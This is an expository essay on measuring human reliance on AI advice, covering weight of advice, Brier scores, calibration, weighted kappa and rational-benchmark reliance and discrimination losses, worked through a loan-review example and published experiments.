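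The difference shows up in real data. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, asked 69 people to forecast figures for a city government, such as the number of applications to a grant programme. They gave participants advice that was set beforehand and labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. They then summarised the same forecasts in both ways.

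| Label on the advice | Fitted slope | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| City's AI system | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI assistant | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

People relied most on the city's system when reliance is measured by the slope, but least when it is measured by the average. Neither ranking is well supported, because the uncertainty around each figure is wide and each label came with different forecasting tasks. Still, a report could summarize the same behavior as 0.65 or 0.38, depending on which measure it used. The capping rule and the cutoff for excluding small gaps hardly affected the averages in this study.

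### When there is no first estimate

A one-stage design does not collect a first estimate, so experimenters cannot compute the weight of advice. They instead use the distance between the reviewer's answer and the system's figure, which does not measure how much the system changed the reviewer's mind. If the system shows 70% and an officer answers 60%, the distance is ten percentage points whether the officer moved up from 30% or thought 60% all along.

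As with verdicts, a separate group that works without the system's output provides a comparison. If officers in that group end up 40 points from the system's figure and officers who see the figure end up 10 points away, seeing it has closed three quarters of the gap. This is similar to an average weight of advice of 0.75.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) uses this distance, which it calls deviation, in an experiment on New York apartment prices. Of 1,250 participants, 252 had no model. The rest saw a model's price for each apartment, and some also saw how the model had calculated it. For ordinary apartments a small deviation was desirable, because the model was more accurate than the participants. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high, so a large deviation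 on these meant the participant had corrected a mistake. Participants who saw the calculation corrected these two prices less than those who saw only the price.

In a later experiment, the researchers asked for an estimate before introducing the model so that they could compute weight of advice. People who saw the calculation corrected the bad prices better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. The researchers suggested that people who had to price the apartment themselves may have been more likely to notice its odd layout. If so, asking for an estimate first improved their reviewing.

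### Allowing people to adjust a recommendation

Sele and Chugunova found in *Putting a human in the loop* (2024) that the distance between a reviewer's answer and the system's figure is a poor guide to whether the reviewer helped. Their 292 participants, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. The answers were percentile ranks rather than probabilities. Participants chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person, and learned that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers selected the estimates so that the two sources never differed by more than two percentiles for the same student.

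One group of 108 participants had to submit the estimate they received, while the other 184 could adjust it first. The first group chose the model 66% of the time. Being able to adjust the estimate raised this by seven percentage points, but it also slightly increased the average prediction error, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

These reviewers changed 63% of the recommendations, even though the recommended figure was already filled in, so they weren't rubber-stamping. But they didn't focus their changes on the worst recommendations. They adjusted 60% of those that were at least 26 percentiles off and 64% of the others. When they made an adjustment, they moved the worst ones by 9.6 percentiles on average and the others by 11.3. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the reviewers failed as an "emergency brake".

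I̶t is less clear that anyone could have pulled it.

The participants saw the same nine facts about each student that the model had used. When a student did much better than those facts suggested, the model made a large error that nobody could have detected from them. The loss of accuracy was also small, at 0.6 of a percentile.

### Accuracy and the Brier score

A student's predicted and actual ranks are on the same scale, so the error is a simple subtraction. An applicant's risk of default is harder to score because the applicant either defaults or doesn't. The Brier score counts a default as 1 and a repayment as 0, and squares the difference between the estimate and the outcome. Lower is better. For the applicant whom A and B reviewed, it gives

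| | Estimate | Score if the applicant defaults | Score if the applicant repays |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate, A and B | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| B's final estimate | 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A's final estimate | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| System | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

A's weight of advice is 0.75 in either case, but following the system improves A's score only if the applicant defaults.

Averages over many cases are more informative than a single outcome, since an applicant with a true default risk of 70% will still repay three times in ten. If 70 out of 100 such applicants default, the system averages 0.21, A 0.22, B 0.27 and the first estimate 0.37. If only 30 default, the order reverses, with the first estimate averaging 0.21, B 0.23, A 0.30 and the system 0.37. Staying close to the system's figures therefore helps only where they are accurate. One repayment doesn't make "70%" wrong, so the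 experimenter has to know how often similar applicants default before calling that figure a planted error.

The Brier score squares the difference so that people do best by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the risk is 70% gets the best expected score by answering 70%. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. If the score were the plain difference, the same person would do better to exaggerate, because answering 100% gives an expected error of 0.30, while answering 70% gives 0.42.

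Noti and Chen scored their experiment both ways. Each of their 1,096 participants estimated the risk for 50 defendants, and the groups differed in when they saw an algorithm's estimate. The table reverses the published scores so that lower is better.

| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Weight of advice | Brier score | Plain error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 0.281 | 0.440 |
| On randomly chosen cases | 0.77 | 0.245 | 0.422 |
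| On every case | 0.32 | 0.230 | 0.422 |
| When a trained program predicted that it would help | 0.81 | 0.219 | 0.378 |
| Only when it was more accurate than their own | 0.79 | 0.175 | 0.347 |
| Algorithm alone | – | about 0.20 | about 0.40 |

People who saw the estimate on every case received advice about three times as often as people in the random group. They gave the estimate less than half as much weight but had a better Brier score, so a high weight of advice does not indicate accurate answers.

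The group guided by the trained program beat the algorithm on plain error and lost to it on the Brier score. Noti and Chen treat this as a draw. I̵n

 a task that asks for probabilities, the Brier score seems the better guide, because plain error rewards extreme answers. Participants in that group answered 0% in 11% of cases and the algorithm never did, which may account for part of the difference. The Brier scores also look less impressive next to a trivial strategy. About three defendants in ten broke their terms, so someone who answered 30% every time would have scored between 0.21 and 0.22.

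### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, of all the applicants to whom it gives a 70% chance of default, 70% default. Calibration alone doesn't make a system useful. If 30% of all applicants default, a system that gives everyone a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish applicants who will default from those who won't.

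A calibrated probability may also fit badly with what the reviewer already believes. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested this with a card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black, and stated how confident they were that it would be red. The player then saw an AI system's probability of red and could revise both answers. For each probability, the researchers built two piles, one with more red cards than the probability implied and one with fewer by the same amount, so the system was calibrated by design.

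The researchers varied the sample of cards that players saw. In one group, the sample from the redder pile of each pair had too many black cards, and the sample from the other pile had too many red ones. Players who felt surer of red than the system's figure warranted were therefore often looking at the less red pile. The researchers call this poor alignment. With good alignment, red is never less likely when both the system's figure and the player's confidence are higher. The largest violation of this rule was 0.20 in the poorly aligned group, 0.06 in a group that saw fair samples, and 0.10 in a third group, whose samples exaggerated the difference between the piles.

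When players' first guess was the worse colour for the pile, those in the two better-aligned groups finished with the better colour more often than those in the poorly aligned group, by at least 15 percentage points. That gap probably overstates the effect of alignment, because the skewed samples also pulled players' first guesses toward the system's. Players in the poorly aligned group therefore disagreed with the system less often and had fewer chances to learn that a guess was bad.

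In a cleaner test, a fourth group of 100 players saw the same kind of skewed samples as the poorly aligned group. This time, the researchers used data from 302 other people to correct the system's figures separately for players with very low, low, high and very high confidence. The largest violation fell from 0.20 to 0.12, while overall calibration hardly changed. Players chose the better colour about two percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain is weak when the first guess was wrong, which is when a reviewer most needs help, and strong when the first guess was already right.

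The lender could run a similar check on its own system by sorting the applicants to whom the system gave about a 70% chance of default by the officer's first estimate. If those who looked safe to the officer default more often than those who looked risky, an officer who combines the two figures in the natural way will do worse than the system alone. The check needs many files because, even with a perfectly calibrated system, four to nine defaults among ten applicants at 70% would not be surprising, and sorting by the officer's estimate makes the groups smaller.

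## Measuring agreement with a category

Many systems turn a score into a label before a reviewer sees it. Suppose the lender calls a default risk below 40% "low", one from 40% to 80% "medium" and anything above that "high". An officer who estimates 38% counts as disagreeing with a system that estimates 42%, even though the estimates are only 4 percentage points apart, because they fall on either side of the 40% cutoff. An officer who estimates 42% counts as agreeing with a system that estimates 78%, a difference of 36 points, because both estimates are labelled medium.

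A and B both started at 30%. After seeing the system's 70%, A moved to 60% and B to 45%. Both are now in the medium band with the system, so both count as agreeing with it completely, although A moved twice as far. Narrower bands would separate A from B, but would also turn more small differences into disagreements.

### Chance and the number of categories

If a reviewer and a system each pick labels at random with equal probability, they will match 50% of the time with two labels and 20% of the time with five. In *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024) compare this to each rolling a fair die with one side per category. Cohen's kappa instead calculates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each category, as if the dice were loaded. These frequencies can affect chance agreement more than the number of categories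 does. If both raters label 80% of applications "low" and split the rest evenly among four other labels, chance agreement is 65%.

An agreement rate of 70% is therefore more impressive with five equally common categories, where kappa is about 0.63, than with two, where it is 0.40. But kappa doesn't make the two tasks comparable. If two people each choose the right category 85% of the time, independently and with their mistakes spread evenly over the other categories, they agree on 73% to 75% of cases with two, three or five categories. Their kappa, however, rises from 0.49 with two categories to 0.60 with three and 0.66 with five. A lender that replaced two labels with five could therefore report a higher kappa even if its staff were no more skilled.

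### Weighted kappa

Ordinary kappa treats "low" against "high" as no worse than "low" against "medium". Weighted kappa gives each kind of disagreement a weight that grows with the distance between the labels:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement ÷ weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose the system labels 50 of the lender's 100 applications low, 30 medium and 20 high. A and B assign their own labels, and each again agrees with the system on 86.

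| System's label | A: low | A: medium | A: high | B: low | B: medium | B: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 46 | 4 | 0 | 43 | 0 | 7 |
| Medium | 4 | 23 | 3 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| High | 0 | 3 | 17 | 7 | 0 | 13 |

All of A's 14 disagreements are one step from the system's label, and all of B's are two steps away. With linear weights, one step counts 0.5 and two steps count 1, so the observed weighted disagreement is 14 × 0.5 = 7 for A and 14 × 1 = 14 for B.

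The chance figure comes from how often each label occurs. The system uses "low" for 50% of applications and each reviewer uses "medium" for 30%, so that combination would occur by chance in 0.50 × 0.30 × 100 = 15 applications. Doing this for every combination gives 42 one-step disagreements and 20 two-step disagreements, for a weighted total of 42 × 0.5 + 20 × 1 = 41.

A: 1 − 7/41 ≈ 0.83

B: 1 − 14/41 ≈ 0.66

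Ordinary kappa is 0.77 for both reviewers. Weighted kappa distinguishes A from B, but it may rank the worse reviewer higher. If 12 of B's 14 changes are corrections and only six of A's are, as in the verdict example, B is the better reviewer despite having the lower weighted kappa. The lender needs a reviewer who will change the label by two steps when the system labels a clearly unsuitable applicant "low".

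The weights are also a choice. Quadratic weights, the other common scheme, use the square of the distance, so one step counts 0.25 and two steps still count 1. They raise A's result to 0.89 and lower B's to 0.54. *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation*, which compared patients' ratings with their physical therapists', got 0.58 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic ones. It called the first "moderate" and the second "substantial", though both came from the same ratings. *The impact of grey zones on the accuracy of agreement measures* repeats a recommendation to use linear weights when reporting a single figure.

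Both schemes assume that a one-step disagreement is equally serious anywhere on the scale. *Inter-rater reliability of the QuIS*, a study of a scale for rating how hospital staff treat inpatients, rejects this assumption and devises its own weights. The lender might do the same. If it refuses only high-risk applicants, confusing low with medium changes no applicant's outcome and could have a weight of 0, while any disagreement that crosses the line between medium and high could have a weight of 1. A would then score 0.81 and B 0.56. The lender should choose the weights before it sees the results, or it could pick whichever scheme gives its staff the best scores.

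The average number of categories between the two labels, 0.14 for A and 0.28 for B, is easier to interpret than kappa and worth reporting alongside it. However, it does not correct for chance agreement, and it still treats every step between categories as equal.

### How the cuts can change a ranking

The position of the cuts can affect weighted kappa even more than the weights do. İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, asked three language models whether research on this kind of surgery should routinely report each of 166 items, such as a particular complication or instrument. The models answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". To compare the answers with three levels of consensus among a panel of surgeons, the researchers grouped the five points into three categories.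 They tried three groupings, with these results for linear weighted kappa:

| Grouping of the five points | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 3, 4–5 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 1–3, 4, 5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 1–2, 3–4, 5 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

Claude ranks first with one grouping and Gemini with the other two, although no answer changed. With the first grouping, all three models matched the panel on about 51% of items. Their kappas differed mainly because they used the top category at different rates, from 81% of answers for Claude to 96% for GPT-5.2. İyigün and colleagues conclude that their data don't support ranking the models by categorical agreement.

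The paper also reports a kappa based on the fair die, with values between 0.01 and 0.04, which looks like almost no agreement beyond chance. Those values correspond to a chance rate of 50%, which is right for two categories. With three categories, the chance rate is 33%, and the same agreement rates give kappas of 0.26 to 0.28.

### What a label means

Two people can choose the same label for different estimates of the risk. If the lender doesn't tell its officers where the cutoffs between categories are, A may take "medium" to mean 20% to 50% while B takes it to mean 40% to 80%. When both accept the system's "medium", the experimenter records two agreements. An officer can also have the same estimate as the system but choose a different label because the officer thinks "high" starts at a lower risk.

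The labels alone don't show which of these has happened. Vanbelle and colleagues give an example in which two experts classified 33 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal, suspicious or pathological. They disagreed on ten, always by one step, and the same expert chose the more serious label every time. That expert may have noticed more warning signs, or may have needed fewer of them to call a recording suspicious. Kappa doesn't show this pattern, because it counts a disagreement the same way in either direction.

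In the surgery study, the models agreed or strongly agreed with reporting 31 items that fewer than half the surgeons had endorsed. Yet they put the items in something like the surgeons' order, with rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.71. Part of the mismatch came from the way the researchers asked. On a subset of 40 items, 95% of GPT-5.2's answers were in the top two categories when it could reply in words, and 65% when it had to return a single digit. (The second prompt also told the models not to decline, so the digit may not be the whole explanation.)

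An experimenter can reduce the ambiguity by printing the cuts next to the labels or asking reviewers for a probability as well as a label. Showing reviewers the exact figure may not be enough, since people can form their own categories. *Coarse categories in a complex world* (Graeber, Roth and Sammon, 2026) found that stock prices responded to company earnings in an S-shaped pattern around category thresholds, and that the pattern was stronger for companies that are hard to value. A loan officer might likewise see a bigger difference between 48% and 52% than between 60% and 75%.

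Some labels, such as "escalate", or "detain" in a bail recommendation, call for an action as well as giving an assessment, whereas "high risk" only describes the applicant. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, describe automated underwriting systems for American mortgages whose labels include "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible". A loan officer who thinks an applicant is safe may still follow "Refer" because the employer requires it. The recommendations also affect how easily the lender can resell the loan, which gives the officer another reason to comply. A high agreement rate would then reflect obedience or commercial judgment, and the officer might still disagree with every assessment.

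A label that triggers a review may not show which way the system leans. Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, models advice to a person who can pay for a closer look at a case before deciding. The best labels in this model depend on when a closer look is worth paying for, so one label can cover cases on both sides of the approval threshold. If a lender refuses applicants at 50% risk or above, "escalate" might include applicants at 45% and at 55%. An officer who escalates both has agreed with the system twice without taking a view on either applicant. A task that uses such labels should have reviewers report separately how risky they think the applicant is and what they would do.

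### An experiment with loan specialists

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested whether reviewers decide better with a score than with a label based on it, which contains less information. They recruited 149 American loan officers, underwriters and processors, who had 12 years of experience on average. After ten practice cases, each specialist decided on 50 real applications from the lender Home Credit, whose records show whether the borrowers later paid on time. A model trained on Home Credit's data scored each applicant's chance of repayment from 0 to 100.

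The specialists worked through five blocks of ten applications, in random order, with a different display in each block. They earned 10 cents for every correct decision, whether an approval or a refusal.

| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The full score | 70% |
| Whether the score was above or below 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above or below 50 | 74% |
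| Whether the score was above or below 70 | 67% |

Dreyfuss and Hoong had predicted before the experiment that the cut at 50 would do best. They started from what someone who knew only the score should do. If *p* is the chance of repayment, *G* is the gain from approving an applicant who repays and *L* is the loss from approving one who doesn't, approval pays when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, when

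*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

The experiment rewarded both kinds of correct decision equally, so *L* equals *G* and the cut is 50%. A lender that loses four times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one should put the cut at 80%.

But the reviewer also reads the application, and the designer of the label doesn't know what the reviewer makes of it. Moving the cut therefore changes both the advice on applicants near the cut and who follows that advice, since "above 70" is a stronger endorsement than "above 30". Dreyfuss and Hoong proved that the best single cut is close to the best cut for a person who knows only the score, under two conditions. A small shift in the cut must not change many reviewers' willingness to follow the label, and the reviewers who follow it must not have formed unusually good or bad impressions of the applicant. The designer then has little to gain by distorting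 the advice to win over more reviewers.

A label can beat the full score because the specialists gave the score too little weight. A specialist with doubts about an applicant might dismiss a score of 55, but can't tell from the label "above 50" whether the score is 55 or 95. With this label, specialists mostly followed the advice when their own estimate of the chance of repayment was between about 40% and 90%, and relied on their own judgment outside that range. The gain came mainly from approving good applicants they would otherwise have refused. They also decided about 7% faster than with the full score.

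The model had all the information on the application form, and the specialists' impressions did not help predict repayment once the score was known. Approving everyone above 50 and refusing everyone else would have been right 82% of the time, so the specialists lost eight percentage points by overruling the label. The experiment shows that a well-placed cut made people follow good advice more often. It doesn't show whether the cut would help them catch more of the system's errors, because the specialists had no information with which to recognise those errors. An officer who has interviewed the applicant might do worse with a label that discourages overruling, and Dreyfuss and Hoong say they are running experiments with private information of this kind.

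The experiment compared only three cuts, so 45 or 60 might have worked as well as 50. The advantage over the full score is also modest. It shrinks from 4.0 to 2.9 percentage points after adjusting for the difficulty of the applications, and the adjusted figure is about twice its standard error. Home Credit has repayment data only for loans it granted, so the applicants had already passed one screening. Dreyfuss and Hoong think this is unlikely to have affected the comparison between displays. They also cite an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which online participants checked facts and did no better with a coarsened signal than with the full one.

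The best cut also differs between specialists. A statistical model based on each specialist's decisions predicted that 30% of them would do best with the cut at 70 and 15% with the cut at 30, and that personal cuts would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a second experiment to test that prediction. The specialists' preferences also varied. When offered a choice of display at the end, 69 chose the full score, 45 chose a label with a cut they set themselves, and 35 chose no AI help.

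## What a good reviewer could have achieved

The simplest benchmark for a reviewer is accepting everything, which scores 80% in the loan example. Reviewer A, at 78%, made the system's results worse, and B, at 90%, improved them.

A and B both agreed with the system 86% of the time, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether they agreed too often or too rarely. A reviewer who rejected all 20 wrong verdicts and no others would agree 80% of the time. But if the files contained no clue as to which verdicts were wrong, each rejection would have a four in five chance of overturning a correct one, and the best a reviewer could do would be to accept all 100, an agreement rate of 100%. The ideal rate therefore depends on what the reviewer can find out, even when the system and its errors are the same.

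### The best score with the information available

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calculates what a perfectly rational person could have scored in the reviewer's place. This person sees the file, the reviewer's first answer and the system's output, and must choose between the two answers. The calculation therefore needs a two-stage design. It also needs a payoff, which in the loan example is one point per correct final answer.

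The choice between a reviewer's first answer and the system's matters only where the two differ. In the two-stage version of the example, A and B each disagreed with the system on 30 files, though not the same 30. A's first answers were right on 70 of the 100 files and B's on 80.

The framework starts with a baseline, the better of two blanket policies: always following the system, or always keeping the first answer. That gives 80% for both reviewers. To do better, the rational person has to use something in the file. Say that some files include a payslip that contradicts the income figure in the system's data, and that the disagreements divide like this:

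| | A's disagreements: system right | A's disagreements: A right | B's disagreements: system right | B's disagreements: B right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payslip contradicts the system's figure | 2 | 8 | 1 | 13 |
| No contradiction | 18 | 2 | 14 | 2 |

The best policy is to keep the first answer when the payslip contradicts the system and to switch to the system's answer otherwise. With this policy, A would have gotten 8 + 18 = 26 of the disagreements right. Adding the 60 files that A and the system both got right from the start gives a benchmark of 86%. B would have gotten 27 disagreements right, which gives a benchmark of 92%.

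A finished eight points below the benchmark, and B finished two points below. Guo and colleagues attribute part of this shortfall to following the system too often or too rarely, and the rest to following it on the wrong cases. A switched to the system's answer 16 times, while the best policy switches 20 times, so A relied on the system too little. To measure how much this lowered A's score, they calculate the best score a rational person could expect if limited to 16 switches. This person would switch on 16 of the 20 files without a contradiction and expect to score 82.8%.

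| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 80% |
| Actual score | 78% | 90% |
| Best score with the same number of switches | 82.8% | 92% |
| Benchmark | 86% | 92% |
| Lost by switching too often or too rarely | 3.2 points | 0 |
| Lost by switching on the wrong files | 4.8 points | 2 points |

Guo and colleagues call the two losses reliance loss and discrimination loss, where "discrimination" means telling cases apart. They report each loss as a fraction of the distance from baseline to benchmark, which is 6 points for A and 12 for B. A and B have the same switch rate, 53%, which is too low for A but exactly right for B, whose first answers deserve more weight.

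A relied on the system too little, even though A accepted 14 of its 20 wrong verdicts. A switched to only four of those verdicts, and refused to switch to a correct one eight times. Guo and colleagues developed their definition partly because of similar puzzles in earlier experiments. People did worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed it more, but researchers traced most of the loss to people accepting its wrong answers.

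The lender could recover at most 3.2 points by telling A to follow the system more often. To recover the rest, it would have to teach A to check the payslips.

The benchmark treats the ten errors that A and the system both made as unavoidable, so a reviewer with worse first answers gets an easier target. A's benchmark is 86%, which is lower than B's score on the same files. A lender deciding whether A should have the job needs a benchmark based on the information in the files, regardless of who reviews them.

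The benchmark is also hard to estimate. I invented at most one clue here, but a real file contains dozens of details, and no two are alike.

If experimenters treat every file as unique, the rational person knows in hindsight who was right each time, and A's benchmark rises to 90%. Guo and colleagues use this figure as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases, find the best policy for each group, and test it on held-out cases. This takes a lot of data. Their illustrative study has 200 people making 20 decisions each.

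### Two experiments measured against the benchmark

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to published experiments. One of these experiments, on predicting re-arrest, mainly concerns the response format. They used the upper bound for the main results and report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions.

In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with different kinds of AI help. In every condition, the AI alone was more accurate than the people it helped. Even a perfectly rational reviewer would have scored only slightly higher than the AI, so agreeing with it nearly every time would have been excellent reviewing in this task. Guo and colleagues conclude that the design was poorly suited to finding out whether people and AI can do better together.

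Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing an AI about as accurate as their participants, who answered questions from the American law school admission test. People with the AI's help did better than people or the AI alone. Explanations of the AI's answers did not improve scores further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people follow the AI too readily. The reanalysis confirms that people followed it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their scores very little. Most of the gap to the benchmark was discrimination loss, because people followed the AI on the wrong questions. To score much higher, they needed help recognising which of the AI's answers to doubt, rather than a warning against trusting it too much.

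### What participants have to know

It would be unfair to hold A to a benchmark that depends on information A never had. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can call participants' decisions flawed only if a rational person who understood everything the researchers told participants could work out the best answer. Participants therefore need to know which answers they can give, how the researchers will score them, and enough about how the information relates to the truth to judge the probabilities.

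The benchmark is then the best choice given that information, which may differ from the choice that turned out well. Hullman and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a weather forecast and decides whether to take an umbrella. If rain was likely enough to justify an umbrella, taking one was the right decision even if the day stayed dry.

Telling participants how accurate the system is may not be enough. Suppose the lender tells its officers that 80% of the verdicts are correct. The system approves 50 applications and refuses 50, and 15 of its 20 mistakes are approvals. An approval is then wrong 30% of the time and a refusal only 10% of the time, but the officers cannot know this. An officer who distrusts both equally is using the lender's figure reasonably.

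Hullman and colleagues checked 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021. Seven used tasks without a suitable right answer, such as rating music recommendations. The other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only ten (26%) gave participants enough information, seven in every condition and three in some. Four papers didn't describe the instructions well enough to tell. The sample predates most research on large language models, so current practice may be better or worse.

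When participants do have enough information, researchers can ask what caused their mistakes. Jessica Hullman lists four possibilities in a blog post about an earlier version of the paper. A loan officer might start with a mistaken idea of how common defaults are, misread the screen, read it correctly but combine it badly with what they already believed, or reach the right probability and then make the wrong choice. An officer who never understood the scoring could appear to be making any of these mistakes.

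Some researchers leave details out on purpose, because real reviewers rely on their own experience and are not given the probabilities. Hullman and colleagues reply that participants then guess the missing details, and there is little reason to think their guesses resemble what they would believe at work. This seems right for members of the public playing loan officer, but it is less convincing for actual loan officers, whom lenders employ for their experience. Hullman and colleagues suggest recording such people's predictions before they see the system's, as Guo and colleagues do, so that the benchmark includes what they already know.

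An experiment that fails the condition can still be useful. If, in a properly randomised comparison, officers with the system's help are more accurate than officers without it, the help made the difference. But the researchers can't conclude that the unaided officers were deciding badly.

### When one mistake costs more than another

So far we have counted every mistake equally. If accepting a wrong verdict does four times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, accepting everything does 20 × 4 = 80 units of harm, compared with 14 × 4 + 8 = 64 under A's reviewing and 34 under B's. A was less accurate than no reviewer, but with this weighting A reduces the lender's losses by a fifth. Because A rejected eight correct verdicts and caught six wrong ones, A's reviewing reduces losses whenever accepting a wrong verdict does more than 1.33 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

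Suppose a missed default costs a lender four times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid. By the rule Dreyfuss and Hoong used to place their cutoff, the lender should refuse anyone with a default risk above 20%. Now suppose the system gives the verdict "repay" to everyone with a default risk below 50%, because its developers wanted it to be right as often as possible. Among 100 applicants with that verdict, 60 have a 10% risk of default and 40 have a 30% risk. One reviewer accepts all 100 verdicts, and another rejects the verdicts for the 40 riskier applicants.

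| | Accepts all 100 | Rejects the riskier 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 100% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 82% | 66% |
| Missed defaults | 18 | 6 |
| Good applicants refused | 0 | 28 |
| Total cost | 72 | 52 |

The second reviewer disagrees with the system 40 times and is wrong in 28 of them, yet costs the lender 28% less. Anyone who saw only the agreement rate and the accuracy would probably retrain this reviewer, which would lose the lender money.

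The four-to-one ratio describes the lender's losses, and the 28 people who were refused might set a different one. A reviewer whose job is to protect applicants could also reasonably give more weight to wrongful refusals. At one to one, the cut-off rises to 50% and the same 40 rejections become mistakes. The experimenter has to choose the ratio and tell the reviewers what it is.

This is also why Hullman and colleagues want researchers to judge answers by the same rule they used to reward them. If the lender pays its officers according to the four-to-one costs but reports their accuracy, officers who did exactly as the payments encouraged will look biased against applicants. Only seven of the 39 studies clearly used the same rule for both. Fourteen paid a flat fee, so participants had to guess how much each mistake mattered unless the instructions explained it. Experimenters can avoid the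 problem by asking for a probability and rewarding it with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. They can then apply any cut-off without misreading what the officer meant.

### When the ground truth is a stand-in

Every score so far depends on the ground truth being right. A lender wants to know whether an applicant is creditworthy, but its records show only whether past borrowers defaulted. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) collects other stand-ins of this kind: re-arrest for reoffending, the cost of care for medical need, and supervisors' reviews for job performance.

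They identify five ways in which a recorded outcome can mislead, and a lender could run into all of them:

- The record measures the wrong thing. A borrower who repays by taking out a worse loan elsewhere goes down as a success.
- The decision changes the outcome. A borrower might default because the lender set a high interest rate, and would have repaid a cheaper loan.
- The lender sees outcomes only for the applicants it approved.
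- Past officers approved some groups more readily than others, so the records contain too few people from the rest.
- Officers acted on things that also affect repayment but never entered the data, such as an applicant's account of a new job.

An officer may reject a "repay" verdict because the applicant could only keep up the payments by borrowing elsewhere. The experimenter scores decisions by whether the loan was repaid, so if the applicant does borrow elsewhere and repays it, the officer's judgment that the loan was unaffordable counts as a false rejection.

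Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on AI-assisted decisions. In 66 of them, the researchers treated the recorded outcome as the outcome that mattered, gave people no information that the system lacked, and assumed that decisions don't affect outcomes. None of the 72 tested how to separate justified scepticism about a system with a poorly chosen target from a dislike of algorithms, even though both produce the same rejections.

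A thought experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues call the "Oracle Test" can help an experimenter spot the problem. The experimenter imagines that the system predicts the recorded outcome perfectly and considers what would still worry them. If the lender would still want an officer to sometimes overrule a perfect prediction of default, default is an incomplete ground truth for judging that officer.

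### When the labels come from people who saw the system's answers

Experimenters can ask people to label the cases instead of relying on recorded outcomes. Because this is slow, they may want an AI system to suggest labels for people to check. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how such suggestions affect the labels. In the study, 410 people recruited online assigned themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, to excerpts from community conversations. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw themes suggested by a language model, and others saw no suggestions.

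The researchers scored GPT-4's tags for 200 excerpts from conversations in New York against the tags from each group. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a system finds most of the right tags and adds few wrong ones. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the tags of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the tags of people who had seen its suggestions as text. The first group found one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, in four excerpts, while the second group found it in 19.

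Choosing among 20 tags is tiring, and the suggestions may have pointed people to themes they would have missed, so some of the change could be an improvement. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert answer to check this against. But we can't fairly test a system, or the people who review it, against labels that the system helped to write.

The loan example shows how much this can distort the results. Suppose the staff who prepared the ground truth had seen the system's verdicts and endorsed ten that were wrong. 80 verdicts are still labelled correct and 20 wrong, but the true figures are 70 and 30. A reviewer who judged every application perfectly would reject all 30 wrong verdicts, but the experimenter would count 20 catches and ten false rejections. The reviewer's measured accuracy would be 90%, the same as B's, and their measured false rejection rate would be 12.5%, which is worse than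 A's.

### X-rays scored against two sets of labels

Labels can cause similar trouble even when no AI helped make them. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 Hungarian high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once alone and once with an AI system, four weeks apart. In the AI session, the students gave their own diagnosis before they saw the system's. The X-rays came from a public collection with existing labels, and the researchers had trained the system on other images from the same collection. They chose the 50 images so that the system's diagnosis matched the labels on 35 of them.

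A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the images without seeing the labels or the system's answers, and settled their differences in a meeting. They placed 23 of the 50 in a doubtful grade between healthy and arthritic. They also judged that five knees labelled healthy were arthritic.

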